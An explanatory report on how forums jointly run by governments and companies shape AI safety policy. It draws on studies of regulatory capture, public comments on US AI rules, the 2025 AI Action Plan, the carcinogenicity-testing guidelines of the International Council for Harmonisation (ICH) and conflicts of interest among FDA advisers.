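# Forums run jointly by governments and companies, and their effect on AI safety policy

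## What a co-convened forum is, and how its effect can be judged

A co-convened forum is a meeting, body or process in which companies or their associations share at least one of six roles with government: hosting, chairing, funding, choosing the participants, setting the agenda and drafting the result. Summits, expert groups, standards committees and talks over voluntary commitments (public promises by a company to a government that no law enforces) can all take this form. Governments that want rules for a new technology usually consult the companies that build it, but in many cases they run the consultation alone. A US federal agency, for instance, publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies this channel for artificial intelligence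 (AI).

Different parties can host a forum, chair it and draft its result, and each role brings a different kind of control. The host controls the date, the place and often the guest list. The chair decides who speaks and when to move to the next topic. The drafter chooses the initial wording, which everyone else must then argue to change. A company may pay for the venue and never see a draft, while a trade association with no part in the hosting may supply the first version of the text. Companies can also help fund government posts. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports one academic's account that some of these posts have no public funding and need outside money.

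Few AI forums give companies all six roles, and formal co-hosting is rare. More often a government hosts and chairs while companies hold one or two of the other roles, sometimes without an announcement. A company that only attends or answers questions holds none of them. Judging a forum's effect therefore has to start with a list of who held which role.

### Expertise, or control of the agenda

The case for sharing a forum is that companies have knowledge governments need. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, from the US policy institute RAND, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because frontier research (work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day) happens mainly in private firms and moves faster than regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025)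 lists tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests and giving models to government for national security tests before release. Officials have few other people to ask whether such tasks are feasible.

Ball also argues that companies need an intermediary they all trust, because firms that swap safety information directly risk an antitrust investigation and much of the information is commercially sensitive. Ball would give that job to a private body, since firms may fear that a regulator would use the information against them. That fear counts against the expectation that companies will speak frankly in a forum that a government helps to run, and so bring safety expertise into policy. Safety expertise here means knowledge of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how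 to prevent it.

The opposite expectation starts from the same fact, that companies know more about their own systems than regulators do. Economists call this information asymmetry. Ball writes that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee. This can happen without corruption, because deference can grow out of ordinary, repeated contact. Companies that also help run the forum gain a second advantage, agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider before anything is drafted or voted on.

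Several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how this works. An expert at a British think tank spoke of companies hosting workshops for policymakers, which lets them frame the question of which AI harms matter most. An AI ethics researcher thought that heavy attention to text and image generation let people ignore police, military and surveillance uses. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, where they have statistics that their opponents lack. An executive at a European think tank said that the stage before anyone has drafted a law is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft will look like.

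Something similar may have happened in the US Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and their accounts of AI's past, present and future effects served as arguments for some forms of regulation and against others. This kind of thematic reading can show which ideas witnesses put to the senators, but not whether the senators would have reached the same ideas without them.

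Both expectations can be true of the same meeting. The former staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Officials may likewise learn something true about one danger at a forum whose programme leaves out another.

### Whose expertise gets a seat

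People with safety expertise have different employers and different concerns. Company safety staff have inside knowledge of the models, but they work for a firm with products to sell. Independent safety researchers at universities and non-profit institutes study many of the same dangers and can criticise more freely, but they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Civil society organisations (non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and consumer bodies) often know most about the people AI is used on, including job applicants, tenants and suspects. Some governments also employ evaluators in AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

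These groups overlap little, at least among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into safety (loss of control, deceptive systems, catastrophic risk) and ethics (bias, accountability, harm to particular groups). The two categories were nearly equal in size, and only 609 papers fell in both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

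The divide is only partial, since about half of those authors had some work on each side by the same keyword test. The data cover only co-authorship at academic conferences, so they leave out most campaigners and don't directly show whom ministries invite.

The split matters for a forum because each camp criticises the other. Critics of safety research say that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks draws money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Engineers sometimes reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The dispute becomes practical when a meeting has only twenty seats and one afternoon. If company safety staff fill the places set aside for safety, the organiser can truthfully announce that safety experts took part, even if no independent researcher or rights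 group did.

Participants can be more or less independent of companies. The ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about a conversation at an academic conference with a small group who were very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large share of them said they had at some point had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Academics who study large models also often need computing power that only companies own. A list of participants by employer is therefore more useful if it also includes their funding and past employment.

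### When influence becomes capture

People who fear company control of the agenda often speak of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues' definition requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that brings it about through a particular mechanism. A bad policy that officials reached without industry is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a rule that serves the public. The classic definition, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, concerns established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues' definition also covers rules too weak to protect anyone, lax enforcement, and regulators with too little money to do their work.

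The same researchers list 15 mechanisms. Some act on policymakers directly, such as lobbying, campaign donations and the "revolving door" of staff between government and industry. Others work through academics, journalists, auditors or public opinion. To find out which mattered in US policy on general-purpose AI, Wei's team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American, and a few worked in the EU or Britain. The interviewer showed them the mechanisms and asked which were currently the most relevant.

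Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers, in 13. Academic capture, in which industry shapes research that later reaches policymakers, came up in ten, and information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, came up in nine. Only one expert mentioned information overload, which means overwhelming officials with material. Setting the agenda is one of a co-convened forum's six roles, so such a forum can directly give companies the mechanism that experts mentioned most often.

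These figures are counts of expert opinions, and the study measured no policy outcome. Wei's team did not choose the interviewees at random and contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers looked for harmful influence in the United States and set aside cases in which industry influence might help the public. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts were describing a contest that was still undecided. Most of them did not believe that industry had already captured US policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation against competitors.

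Even the first half of the definition was hard to specify. When the interviewer asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people may agree on every fact about a forum and still disagree about whether capture occurred, if one values rapid innovation and the other values privacy.

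### Four measures

What happened at each stage of a forum is easier to establish than whether capture occurred. Four measures cover the stages, from the invitations to what follows the event.

| Measure | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who gets in, and who speaks? | Invitation lists, seats, speaking time |
| Agenda | Which questions do participants discuss, and which never come up? | Programmes, early outlines, topics that someone proposed without success |
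| Text | How does the final document compare with what each side asked for? | Written submissions, successive drafts |
| Follow-through | What did governments and companies do afterwards? | Laws, budgets, test results, enforcement |

Membership, the final text and its enforcement can each mislead when considered alone. A union may have a seat but no effect, while a company without a seat may have supplied the draft. A text may look like a defeat for industry because companies asked for far more than they expected to get. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an article in The Regulatory Review by University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese, describes an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a standard, cutting its costs from tens of billions of dollars to "only" billions. The industry has gained from its lobbying but is still worse off than it would be with no regulation.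 Even a strict text costs a company little if nobody enforces it.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Even if the text matches what a company wanted, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for alleging capture. Anyone making the allegation should first give an account of the public interest that others could refute, then show that policy moved away from it and toward industry. They should also show that industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Benefit to industry is not enough, because coincidence, mistakes or sound regulation can also benefit industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but they think overdiagnosis is a much more common error.

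In the book's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter notes that generations of researchers have found agency decisions partly follow the wishes of regulated firms. But he argues that few could rule out other explanations, such as ordinary political representation or a public interest that happened to coincide with the industry's. According to Coglianese, influence is hard to detect because researchers can observe only the lobbying. To find influence, they have to estimate what officials would have done without it.

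A change of government is a rival explanation that is especially hard to rule out. A new administration that campaigned on lighter regulation may write exactly the policy companies asked for, and might have done so even if they hadn't asked. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it than when an agency starts it on its own. But an election doesn't rule out industry influence, because companies also donate to campaigns and shape what candidates believe.

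In an essay on the website ProMarket, Carpenter proposes a partial remedy, which is to treat a statute's intent as a stand-in for the public interest and look for departures from it. This suits an agency with a founding law, but it helps less with AI, where a forum often meets before any statute exists and may influence what the statute will say.

An invented case shows why a forum's effect is hard to judge. A ministry and a trade association of AI developers run a two-day forum, and the association writes the programme. In the closing statement, developers promise to test new models before release for any help they could give in making biological weapons. The statement omits workplace surveillance, which a union had asked the ministry to include. It would read the same under any of three explanations. The developers' safety staff may have brought test results that no ministry could have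 produced, and officials sensibly gave that danger most of the time. The association may have filled the programme with a test its members already ran and dropped a product they sell. Or an election may have fallen between the first outline and the closing session, bringing in a minister who had promised employers no new rules.

Dated outlines of the programme would help, because they would show whether surveillance was dropped from it before or after the association joined, and before or after the election. A record of what the developers were already doing would also help, since a promise to continue existing practice is weak evidence that expertise changed policy. If the test results persuaded officials, internal notes or a later budget for government testers would probably show it. A comparable forum that the ministry ran without the association would come closest to showing what would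 have happened in its absence. Much of this material stays private, which is one reason Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. The public record is thinnest at the agenda stage, where a topic removed early may leave no trace in any published document.

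## Written public comments on US AI policy

When a US agency requests written comments, officials choose the questions, set the deadline, read the submissions and write the result. Anyone may submit, and a company has the same formal standing as a student or a union. It holds none of the six roles that define a co-convened forum. Open written consultation is therefore a useful baseline for judging what companies gain from helping to run a forum, beyond what they can already get by commenting.

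### From draft to final rule

The more formal kind of consultation is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes the steps. Congress passes a statute that leaves the details to an agency. The agency drafts a rule and, if the rule is significant, sends it to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review on the president's behalf. The agency then publishes the draft with its legal basis, reasoning and evidence, and accepts written comments for a fixed period. After reading the comments, the agency may change the draft or leave it as it is. OIRA can review the text again before the agency issues the final rule, which binds the public much as a statute does.

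Commenters have a right to participate in this process but, as Yackee notes, no right to influence it. However, the agency must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored the record.

The Act also allows narrow exceptions to public comment, and agencies can stretch them. In *Access Denied*, a Union of Concerned Scientists report, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules at six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, and found that the agencies had skipped public comment on 182 of them. Some of those rules may fall within the lawful exceptions, but even then people who never see a draft can't influence it through comments.

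A request for information is the looser kind of consultation. An agency publishes a topic or a list of questions, without any draft, and collects answers by a deadline. It does not have to write a rule afterward, and without a final rule it has no legal duty to respond to the comments.

### Who supplies the evidence

Companies might dominate an open channel by flooding officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a strategy legal scholars call information capture. Tran and colleagues tested whether this happens in AI policy by counting the sources that commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". The search returned 208 results, from which they kept 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for each proposed rule or request. All 40 had led to some government response,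 such as guidance or a report.

The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. It also removed duplicates from letter-writing campaigns. That left 2,664 comments, so the results cover only long submissions, most of them from organisations.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the sentences that cited a source, along with the source. The team checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 at finding citations, where 1 is perfect. The final set had 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites and the rest to research articles, government documents and legal sources.

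Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression that adjusts for comment length and allows for the same organisation commenting on many dockets. The results are rate ratios, which are a group's expected number of citations divided by the number expected from a business comment of the same length. A ratio of 2 means twice as many citations.

| Type of commenter | Rate ratio against business | 95% confidence interval |
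|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

The model estimates about four citations in a business comment of typical length, which implies nearly ten in a university comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests to Tran's team that firms send informal comments themselves and leave legal arguments to their associations.

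About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but the other groups cited their own about as often. The team had expected businesses in particular to rely on their own research, as food companies do in public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations, and these 38 included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses.

Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations, with no reliable difference between groups. In an exploratory analysis, 64.1% of companies' citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

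Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry achieves information capture through public comments alone. Their conclusion seems right for citations, but citations measure how well a writer documents a claim, not how much the writer knows. For example, a developer can describe how its own model behaved in a test without citing anyone. Companies can also save their best arguments for lobbying and congressional testimony, where the researchers say industry has an enormous advantage.

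The study also calls civil society organisations "honest brokers" because they cite so many kinds of source. In science policy, the term means an adviser who widens the range of options. This use of it is harder to accept, because the data do not record which options a comment supports, and a campaign group can cite fifty sources in favour of a single demand.

The researchers also say they did not examine how commenters used each source, do not know what the cited websites contain, and could not measure any effect on regulators because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

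### Whether comments change rules

Evidence on the influence of comments has to come mostly from other fields, where agencies have finished many rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

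Newer work casts doubt on how much commenters influence rules. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that citing comments helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping its own policy. A citation in a final rule is therefore weak evidence that the comment influenced it.

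*DOCKET* (2026), a project that tests AI tools for policy feedback, finds similar results for individual provisions. A language model compared 1,000 comments with the proposed and final provisions they concerned. In 13.8% of cases the agency had adopted wording from the comment, and in another 15.8% it had addressed the concern in its own words. In 35.4% it had rejected the suggestion. The sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added, so the comments' success rate across whole rules is probably lower.

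Agencies also make many revisions without prompting. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided rules from the Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the link between comments and revision was too weak to be conclusive. A commenter who asks for a change and gets it may have asked for something officials were going to do anyway.

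Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of highly salient regulations, found that commenters' requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, while their requests to change substance did so much less often.

Groups can also lobby out of public view after the comment period closes, while the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the final text. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied during the review, but not when only public interest groups did. This is an association, and businesses may lobby on the rules where they expect to succeed. Even so, it suggests that a public comment period does not prevent less visible lobbying from affecting the final rule.

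### The AI Action Plan consultation

The largest open consultation on US AI policy was a request for information about what the federal AI action plan should contain. President Trump signed an order calling for the plan on 23 January 2025, and the White House science office took public comments from 6 February to 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has posted 10,068 responses.

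Individuals sent more than 9,000 responses, while organisations, non-federal government bodies and academics sent about 755. The share from individuals was unusually large. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three countries, describes an Australian consultation in which individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms about 24%. The mix depended partly on how each government publicised its request.

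The request had a narrower agenda, calling for actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Commenters could still argue for stricter rules, but the request did not ask about them.

In their comments, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted more energy for data centres and faster adoption of AI in government. OpenAI and Google also wanted relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted works. Anthropic put more weight on government testing of models for national security risks, tighter export controls on chips and better security at the laboratories.

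The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. The plan is advisory, but three executive orders released with it bind federal agencies. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compares the plan with the main themes of the 755 submissions. The table adds the developers' requests.

| Topic | What submissions asked for | What the plan contained |
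|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | More power and a stronger grid, from companies and many others | Grid investment, plus faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| State AI laws | Federal law to override them, from OpenAI and Google | An instruction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds |
| Copyright | Freedom to train, from OpenAI and Google; protection from infringement, from nearly all individuals | Nothing |
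| High-risk uses of AI | Risk-based rules, from many organisations | No guardrails beyond work by the federal standards agency, NIST |
| Privacy | A national privacy law, from many organisations | No proposal for one |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |

The plan fits the companies' requests better than those of the groups that wanted guardrails. But, as with regulatory capture in general, this is weak evidence that the companies' submissions shaped the plan. The president had promised to remove barriers to AI before anyone submitted comments. The White House had also backed a moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in Congress before the plan came out. And officials gave prominence to "woke AI", a topic that few organisations had asked them to address.

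Judging the plan by its text alone can be misleading on copyright. When Trump launched the plan, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation, which was much closer to the companies' position than to that of the thousands of worried individuals. The plan itself does not mention copyright, so its text appears to favor neither side.

Tracing the source of any particular sentence in the plan would be even harder. The submission from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital rights group, carries a standard notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". The government posted the responses but not drafts of the plan or records of officials' meetings.

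### A record without a reply

By answering the request, a safety researcher created a dated public document that journalists, congressional staff and later officials can quote. NITRD (2025) promised to consider the same responses when updating the government's strategic plan for AI research, so a submission could be used twice. The high share of preprints in Tran's data also suggests that findings can enter the record before peer review, which helps in a fast-moving field. The public record is incomplete, however, and Tran's team had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published.

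A researcher who submitted a comment had no right to a reply. An agency that ignores a serious warning about a model during rulemaking risks losing in court, but the White House could publish its plan without explaining why it had disregarded any submission. Submitting a comment also did not lead to a meeting, where an official might ask how sure the researcher was or a company engineer might have to answer the warning.

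The format also excluded companies' confidential information. CDT's letter carries a notice that it contains no proprietary or confidential information, and the request asked every respondent for the same assurance. A public comment was therefore not a suitable place for a developer's unpublished results showing that its model could help an attacker, and officials who wanted that evidence had to ask for it privately.

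## Drug regulation: joint standards and advisory votes

Drug companies have had a much larger part in writing their own rules than public comment would give them. In 1990, drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to write common guidelines on the tests a company must carry out before it can sell a new medicine. ICH still does this work, and was renamed the International Council for Harmonisation in 2015. It is the fullest known example of a forum run jointly by governments and companies, and it is old enough for researchers to have studied what happened after regulators adopted one of its guidelines.

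### Who ran ICH

Each region sent a regulator and a trade association of companies that develop new drugs. The United States, for example, sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, each of the six bodies had two members on the steering committee, so industry held half the seats. The committee decided which testing requirements to harmonise and set the resulting standards.

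The industry's global federation, IFPMA, housed ICH's secretariat in its Geneva head office and at first paid for it. Industry representatives also chaired committees that set standards, until criticism led ICH to reserve the chair for regulators in 2012. Companies therefore shared in all six roles that define a co-convened forum over ICH's first two decades.

Access was narrow even within the industry. In 2014 ICH refused the international association of generic drug makers a seat on its steering committee. A legal commentary on JD Supra called the reasons unclear. No patient group, consumer body or university had a seat either.

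### From concept paper to guideline

In *Regulatory science*, a report on a 2014 symposium, Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug agency outlines how a guideline begins. Someone submits a concept paper to the steering committee. If the committee takes up the topic, an expert working group of scientists from the regulators and the companies drafts a text and revises it until its members agree. The committee then accepts the draft, and each regulator publishes it for comment in its own region. Only the regulators sign the final version, and each puts it into effect at home.

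Industry therefore never had the formal power to adopt a rule. It influenced the rules earlier, when the committee chose topics and the working group settled the wording. Regulators and companies had already agreed on a draft by the time outsiders could comment.

The forum's purpose also limited its agenda. ICH existed to remove differences between national testing requirements, which cost companies money and time. MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, pointed out that no effective set of international laws held drug companies accountable in every country where they operated, and that industrialised countries had promoted harmonisation instead.

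### Cancer tests before and after 1997

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the ICH negotiations and argued that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser safety testing, including looser testing of new drugs for cancer risk. Abraham and Ballinger (2012) summarise that work in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* and follow the cancer tests through the next decade, using documents and 53 interviews with regulators, company scientists and academics.

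Regulators rely on animal tests because a drug may take decades to cause cancer in people, far longer than any clinical trial lasts. Quick laboratory tests can detect substances that damage DNA, but some drugs promote tumours without damaging it, and the main way to find those drugs was to dose rodents for most of their lives.

By the late 1970s regulators in all three regions required such lifetime studies in two species, rats and mice. Abraham and Ballinger conclude that ICH had nothing to harmonise on this point, and that its members negotiated a reduction in testing requirements. Industry and the European regulators proposed to drop the mouse study, arguing that tumours in mice were poor evidence of the risk to people. The FDA refused, because a substance that causes cancer in more than one species is the most likely to endanger humans. The two sides compromised on a new, short test in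 genetically engineered mice, and ICH approved the change in 1997.

| | Before the guideline | After the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Lifetime study, usually 18 to 24 months | The same |
| Mice | Lifetime study, usually 18 to 24 months | Companies could substitute a six-month test in engineered mice |
| Mice per sex at each dose | 50 | 15 in the short test, later raised to 25 |

For the new test, scientists either give mice a gene linked to human cancer or remove a gene that suppresses tumours. These mice are already part of the way to developing cancer, so a drug that causes cancer should produce tumours sooner. When ICH approved the test, the idea was plausible, but nobody had checked whether it could reliably identify carcinogens. Some regulators and academics outside ICH called its inclusion premature.

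### The case for the change

Supporters of ICH, such as Onodera, say that different national requirements use up time and energy, can delay a drug's arrival in some countries, and cause animal tests to be repeated unnecessarily. Pierre-Louis Lezotre, an industry executive quoted in The Medicine Maker, recalls that Japanese patients used to wait on average three years longer than Europeans or Americans for a new medicine.

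These are good reasons for common standards, but they apply unevenly to the mouse study. All three regions already had the same requirement, so dropping the study did not remove a difference between them. The Japanese delay had several causes, and from the mid-2000s Japan's health ministry took its own measures to shorten it. Dropping the study does save animals, because the short test needs only half as many mice per group, even after regulators raised the number.

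Companies also saved about $750,000 per drug, or 30 to 50% of the cost of the mouse study, according to an estimate reported by Abraham and Ballinger. An FDA regulator told them that saving time was worth far more, because an extra year of patent protection for a best-selling drug could bring in a billion dollars. But the short test alone could not provide that extra year, because companies usually ran it alongside a rat study that still took up to two years.

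### Checking the new test

ICH members recognised that the test needed checking, and the regulators let industry do it. About thirty companies, most of them drug makers, provided the core funding for the $35 million programme, which involved 55 laboratories. Advisers from government and universities sat on some subcommittees, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The organisers did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, which has long experience in classifying carcinogens. One industry leader of the programme justified this by calling the agency "political".

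Industry scientists chose 21 substances to test, only six of which were known to cause cancer in humans. Testing harmless substances shows how often a test raises a false alarm, which can stop a company from selling a safe drug, while testing known carcinogens shows how often it misses one, which can put patients at risk. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have picked different substances but "went along with" the selection.

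The laboratories ran 32 tests on the six human carcinogens. The engineered mice correctly identified them in 17 tests (53%), missed them in nine and gave unclear results in six. Their results were 82% correct for substances that cause cancer only in rodents and 100% correct for those that cause it in neither rodents nor humans. Many people in industry and the regulatory agencies found these results reassuring, but Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity concluded that none of the engineered mice were suitable to replace the lifetime mouse study.

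The 53% figure is for the short test alone, but the guideline pairs that test with a lifetime rat study. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that the pair did better than the short test by itself. A fair judgment would compare the old pair of studies with the new pair, and six carcinogens are too few for a firm answer.

### What regulators did when the test failed

Companies using the engineered mice mostly chose the type least likely to give a positive result. One type gave positive results for 60% of the drugs companies tested on it, often when the rat study was negative. Companies attributed these results to grooming and skin wounds, and they rarely chose that type. They came to prefer a mouse without the tumour-suppressing gene p53. By the mid-2000s the FDA had received 17 applications that included results from this mouse, and 16 of the results were negative.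 Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive in the rat study and in the standard laboratory tests for DNA damage.

Regulators lost confidence in the results. The European agency and the FDA recommended 25 animals per group instead of 15, and scientists increasingly proposed running the test for nine months instead of six. This reduced the savings that had attracted companies.

Abraham and Ballinger see this history as partial regulatory capture followed by a recovery. They think regulators let industry control the checks, ignored early signs of trouble, and acted only when their own reputations were at risk. Regulators and companies usually say that both sides were learning, and that they tried a promising method and corrected it as evidence came in.

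The case for regulatory capture has strong evidence of intent, because people in the industry told interviewers they wanted a test that would not raise too many alarms. There is also evidence that regulators accepted a weaker test than they would have designed themselves. The evidence of harm is thinner. Abraham and Ballinger show that the mouse test could miss carcinogens, which is a risk to patients, but they do not trace any cancers to the change. The case for capture is serious but incomplete by the demanding standard that Carpenter and Moss set.

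Within the same forum, European officials supported dropping the mouse study, while the FDA resisted and obtained a replacement test. Companies' participation had less effect on a regulator willing to argue about the science.

The requirement loosened further in 2022, when ICH adopted an addendum that lets a company argue, from other evidence about a drug, that the two-year rat study would add nothing useful. Some industry scientists had hoped for this in the early 2000s, when the chair of the checking programme proposed making lifetime rodent studies optional in most cases.

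### The 2015 reform

Criticism of the industry's role eventually led ICH to change its structure. On 23 October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law with two governing bodies. An assembly of all members approves guidelines and controls the organisation, while a management committee mainly handles administration and money. PharmTech (2015) described these roles before the change and expected regulators to dominate, with decisions still made by consensus where possible. The reform also aimed to make ICH less dependent on industry funding, according to slides published by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO).

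Regulators now hold the leading posts. In 2017 the chairs and vice-chairs of both bodies came from the European, Japanese and American authorities, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Meeting in Geneva, Switzerland, 11–16 November 2017* (2017). By then ICH had 15 members and 24 observers, and had admitted the generic drug makers it had earlier refused.

Companies gave up chair positions and some financial control but kept their places on the management committee, where *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* lists the three founding trade associations alongside the three founding regulators. Industry scientists also still sit in the working groups that draft guidelines. IFPMA's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015) welcomed the reform as a way to build on ICH's record and make it a truly global initiative. Expanding the membership brings in more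 regulators, but the industry's role in choosing topics and writing first drafts mattered most in the mouse dispute, and the reform changed that role least.

### How experts with company ties vote

ICH works by consensus and does not publish how each expert argued, so its records cannot show whether individual experts favour the companies that pay them. Researchers can study this in the FDA's advisory committees, because transcripts record each member's vote. These committees are panels of outside specialists who meet in public to judge a new drug. The FDA hosts the meetings, appoints the members and writes the questions. The company seeking approval (the sponsor) presents its data and takes questions, and then the members vote.

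Companies hold none of the six roles here, but many panel members have worked for them as consultants, speakers or researchers. The panels' votes are advisory, but Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, report that the FDA follows the panels' recommendations in full 84% of the time and in part another 10%.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, collected the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial tie to a company with an interest in the outcome. The FDA excluded members in only 1% of cases. To analyze votes, the researchers took one yes-or-no question on a specific drug from each of 76 meetings. They left out the 34 unanimous votes and the meetings without any ties, since neither can show a difference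 between members. They compared members with and without ties within each remaining meeting, so that differences in the strength of the drugs between meetings would not distort the results.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a much larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She modeled how a member's financial interests change the odds of voting for the sponsor, and separated members tied only to the sponsor from those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

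| Study | Member's tie | Result | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Any affected company | Relative risk 1.10 | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | A competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | The sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 | No, only 11 meetings |
| Pham-Kanter | The sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | Yes |
| Pham-Kanter | The sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | No |
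| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor's advisory board only | Odds ratio 4.97 | Yes |

Relative risks and odds ratios are not directly comparable. A relative risk of 1.10 means that if 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, about 66% of members with ties do. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. Starting from the same 60%, an odds ratio of 1.49 gives about 69%, and 4.97 gives about 88%.

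In Lurie's results, members with ties to a competitor were more favourable to the drug than others, while members with ties to its maker were not, which looks odd. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with strong ties to the maker, and that a tie to any company may indicate a generally friendly attitude to industry. They also say that the group with ties to the maker was too small for its result to be reliable.

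Pham-Kanter's larger data set shows a clearer pattern, in which votes are linked to exclusive ties to the sponsor but not to mixed ties. One explanation is financial, since a member who also consults for a competitor has something to lose if the sponsor's product is approved. Another is selection, since a firm tends to invite people who already believe in its product onto its advisory board, while experts hired by many firms may be chosen for their general standing. The data cannot separate these explanations because ties are not assigned at random.

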